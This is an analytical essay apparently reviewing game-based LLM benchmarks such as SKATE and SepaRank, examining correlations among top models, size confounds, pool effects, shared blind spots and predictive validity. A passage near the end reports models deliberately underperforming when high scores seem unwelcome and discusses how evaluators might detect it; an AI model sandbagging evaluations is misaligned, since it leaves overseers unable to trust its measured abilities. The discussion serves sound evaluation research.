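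If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the models' abilities have a standard deviation of 3, the correlation is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.90. Among the leaders alone, the abilities might have a standard deviation of only 0.5, and the correlation falls to 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.20. The tests are as accurate as before, but the leaders are too similar for the tests to rank them reliably.

The eight models in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking are an extreme case. In the three competitions, AIME, BRUMO and HMMT, the four stronger models scored between 82% and 98%, and the four weaker ones between 1% and 28%. If we rank the models in the order they appear in Marro and colleagues' chart of solver scores, the ranking's correlation with AIME is 0.83 for all eight models. For the four stronger models alone, the correlation is 0.2 with AIME, −0.2 with BRUMO and −0.3 with HMMT.

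Correlations from four models mean very little, and the competitions can't reliably rank these four either. Three of them scored between 94.9% and 95.8% on AIME, with margins of error of about 4 points. This is a problem for the whole approach, because a saturated test can't confirm that a new ranking is right.

Marro and colleagues also tested whether their scores predict games that they had left out of the calculation. The predictions were correct 92.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for always guessing the more common result. But a much simpler rule does almost as well. It divides the models into four strong ones and a weaker group, and predicts that a solver fails only when a weaker model answers a strong model's question. Their published win rates imply that this rule is right in 1,736 of the 1,897 games, or 91.5%. The rule was chosen after the results were known and gives no probabilities,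 but it also does not rank the models within either group. So nearly all of the 92.2% could come from knowing which four models are strong.

None of the three teams reports the correlation for the strongest models separately, which would be the obvious check. Even if they did, there may be too few such models to estimate it precisely. Estimating a correlation of 0.6 to within about 0.1 would take about 160 models, far more than there are leading models.

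### Could the tests agree because of model size?

Larger models tend to do better at everything, so two tests can agree without measuring the same skill. If two sets of scores each have a correlation of 0.9 with model size and nothing else in common, their correlation with each other will be 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Marro and colleagues found a correlation close to this with the mathematics competitions.

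Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found signs of this in a public leaderboard. When he applied the method psychologists use to look for general intelligence in test scores, the dominant factor seemed to be a stand-in for model size. Subtracting the effect of size would overcorrect, since size is one reason models become more able. Kearns instead built a statistical model in which size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores with some error. It predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than an existing method based on the relationship between size and performance.

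Han and colleagues ran a similar analysis and report that the version of SepaRank with more reasoning has a correlation of 0.95 with the main factor behind the benchmark scores, which they call general intelligence. But MMLU-Pro has the same correlation, and the lowest of the 13 benchmarks has a correlation of 0.72. SepaRank therefore behaves like a good conventional benchmark on this measure, and the factor could still mostly reflect model size. They don't adjust for size, which would be difficult because companies rarely publish the size of their best models. Adjusting for it would be easier in a game between open-weight models.

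A test of discriminant validity would check whether a game's scores agree less with benchmarks for other abilities than with benchmarks for the same ability. Ordinary benchmarks do badly on this test. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks. On average, benchmarks for the same capability correlated no more strongly with one another than with benchmarks for other capabilities. Whether two benchmarks both used a language model as the judge was a better predictor of their similarity than whether they tested the same concept. That finding held when the researchers replaced the judge on four of the benchmarks.

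Methods such as *League of LLMs*, where models grade the answers, should therefore be compared with tests that have fixed answers. SepaRank, however, is meant to measure general ability, so it isn't clear which benchmarks it should correlate with only weakly. Its correlation is 0.95 with Winogrande, a set of everyday sentence puzzles, and 0.70 with AIME. Unless researchers say in advance which correlations should be low, they can explain either result afterwards.

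### What happens when the pool changes?

All these ratings are relative. In *MathDuels*, for instance, Xu and colleagues set the scale by fixing one reference model's rating, so GPT-5.4's rating of 2268 shows how it compares with the other entrants, but not what it can do.

In SepaRank, a model's score depends on how far it is above or below the field's average in each round, measured in units of the field's spread. If several weak models join, the average falls and the existing models' scores rise, although none of them has improved.

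The pool of solvers also affects which questions askers have reason to write. In SepaRank, an asker earns 0.96 when five confident solvers split three to two, but 0.16 when only the best solver knows the answer and the other four give a probability of 0.5. The reward is therefore small for questions that would set the best model apart. Han and colleagues propose drawing strong solvers more often as the game goes on, which would give askers more reason to separate the leaders.

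The choice of models can reverse a correlation even in a pool of 188, so it can certainly do so in a pool of 11. *BenchScope* (2026) describes a group of 188 models in which those with higher scores on MATH tended to have lower scores on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories (a correlation of −0.64). Among all 4,576 models on the leaderboard, the correlation was positive. The different mix of model sizes explains most of the reversal, though the correlation within the 188 was still negative after adjustment for size.

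Near-identical models are another problem, because they effectively give one model several votes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) avoided this by choosing 114 models whose patterns of right and wrong answers all had correlations below 0.8 with one another. A game could select its solvers in the same way.

The most direct check is to change the pool and see whether the ranking stays the same. Gould and colleagues did part of this by adding the two Sonnets in either order, and the other models kept their places. When they compared prompts, using only four models, Sonnet 3.5 always came first and Haiku 3 last. But the central test always started with puzzles from the same four askers. Starting with four different askers would better test whether the ranking depends on which models write the questions.

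For Ask-E, the check would take almost no extra work. Each session involves only two solvers, so Pratt and colleagues could leave out the sessions with a given family of solvers and recompute the askers' rates. The rates would certainly change with a stronger pool, since even the best asker did worst when both solvers were large. It's less clear whether the askers' ranking would change.

### Could all the askers miss the same thing?

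A game can't show how well models answer a kind of question that no asker thinks of. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that all the models in SKATE may share such a blind spot.

The askers' examples suggest that they used only part of what the format allows. Almost any problem that a computer can solve could become a SKATE puzzle. When Gould and colleagues asked GPT-5 for ideas, it wrote programs about routes through a grid, graph colouring and chess endings. One counts the paths between opposite corners of a grid that move only right or up and avoid the middle point. But when the models in the tournament could choose freely, they concentrated on algorithms and details of programming. SKATE's ratings therefore provide little evidence about spatial reasoning, even though the format could test it.

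The similarity filter doesn't prevent this, because it compares a new puzzle only with the same asker's earlier ones. Six askers could all write the same kind of puzzle, and a hundred such puzzles may provide much less information than a hundred different ones. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) found that models' results on different questions in a benchmark are correlated, partly because language models have common points of failure. Allowing for these correlations changed the rankings on major benchmarks.

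To look for blind spots, researchers could add puzzles from outside the game, such as the chess and grid programs, and see whether the ranking changes. Gould and colleagues suggest giving askers a varied set of starting questions but leave this to future work. Repeating the same game would reduce the effect of luck, including cases where equally able solvers get different results by chance, but shared blind spots, self-preference, rewards for false commitments and faulty questions that survive a filter would remain.

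### Does a low score mean the model can't do better?

Claude Opus 4.8 ranked lower than Han and colleagues expected in the program version of SepaRank. They attribute this mainly to its performance as an asker, because it wrote programs that were easy to follow. Of its programs, 92% had comments and 70% described the calculation as it went along. It also committed to the true output 97.5% of the time, although false commitments earned more. These habits are good in a programmer but lowered its score in this game.

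A simple test of this explanation would be to give the solvers Opus 4.8's programs again without the comments. If the solvers then disagreed much more, Opus 4.8's low score would partly reflect helpfulness rather than a lack of ability. Han and colleagues don't report such a test.

"Weak-to-strong benchmarking" reports that Kimi K2.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly in the main experiment, which used minimal reasoning, and did better when they could reason at length. This supports the idea that the reasoning setting held them back. It also means that the main ranking can't be read as a ranking of the models at their best.

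Instructions can have a similar effect. SKATE's prompt offers an asker one point for a valid puzzle and one for every puzzle it answers correctly, including its own. The prompt also encourages the asker to write puzzles its opponents can't answer, but offers no points for doing so. An asker that writes easy puzzles might just be trying to collect points, even though the actual ranking doesn't use them.

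A model might also do badly on purpose. In experiments, some models have deliberately given wrong answers when the prompt implied that a high score would have unwelcome consequences. Models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and in these games they usually don't need to work it out, because the prompts describe the contest openly. Gould and colleagues suggest that future tournaments might reveal models underperforming on purpose early in a game, but they didn't look for this.

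Deliberate underperformance would be especially hard to detect in an asker. The weaker askers in Ask-E failed mostly because their questions were too easy, and a strong asker trying to score low could write easy questions too. A solver that underperformed carelessly might fail many easy questions but solve hard ones. This pattern is very unlikely under the Rasch model, so researchers could search the results for it. A more careful solver would fail only the hard questions and look exactly like a weaker model. To test for this, researchers could change the incentives in the prompt, or train the model briefly on similar questions, and see whether its score jumps. SKATE, Critique-Resilient Benchmarking and SepaRank do not report such an experiment.

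### Do the scores predict results on new tasks?

Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and code, where a program or a short argument can establish the correct answer. Marro and colleagues leave open whether their method would work for ethics, creative writing or policy. They consider only the solver scores a measure of capability, and warn against treating the asker scores as a measure of general ability outside the game.

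SepaRank goes further, because one version accepts any yes-or-no question. For example, one asker asked whether France shares a land border with Brazil, which it does through French Guiana. This version's ranking was close to the program version's, which is encouraging. But both versions used the same 11 models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.5, and such a wide range of ability would produce a high correlation here as well.

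Predicting performance on new tasks would be stronger evidence than another correlation with old benchmarks. Researchers could choose several strong models that a game ranks clearly but older tests can't separate, publish the ranking, and then test the models on tasks created after the game. New competition problems would work for mathematics, and real projects with measurable results would be better for other subjects. Each model could attempt hundreds of tasks, which would partly make up for the small number of models.

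A game's predictions should be more accurate than predictions based on existing benchmark scores, the models' release dates and, where known, their sizes. Predicting that GPT-5.5 will beat GPT-4o mini isn't informative, because people already expect that result. Marro and colleagues used the right kind of test when they predicted the results of omitted games, but those games came from the same tournament. No one seems to have published a test of this kind on outside tasks for SKATE, Critique-Resilient Benchmarking or SepaRank.
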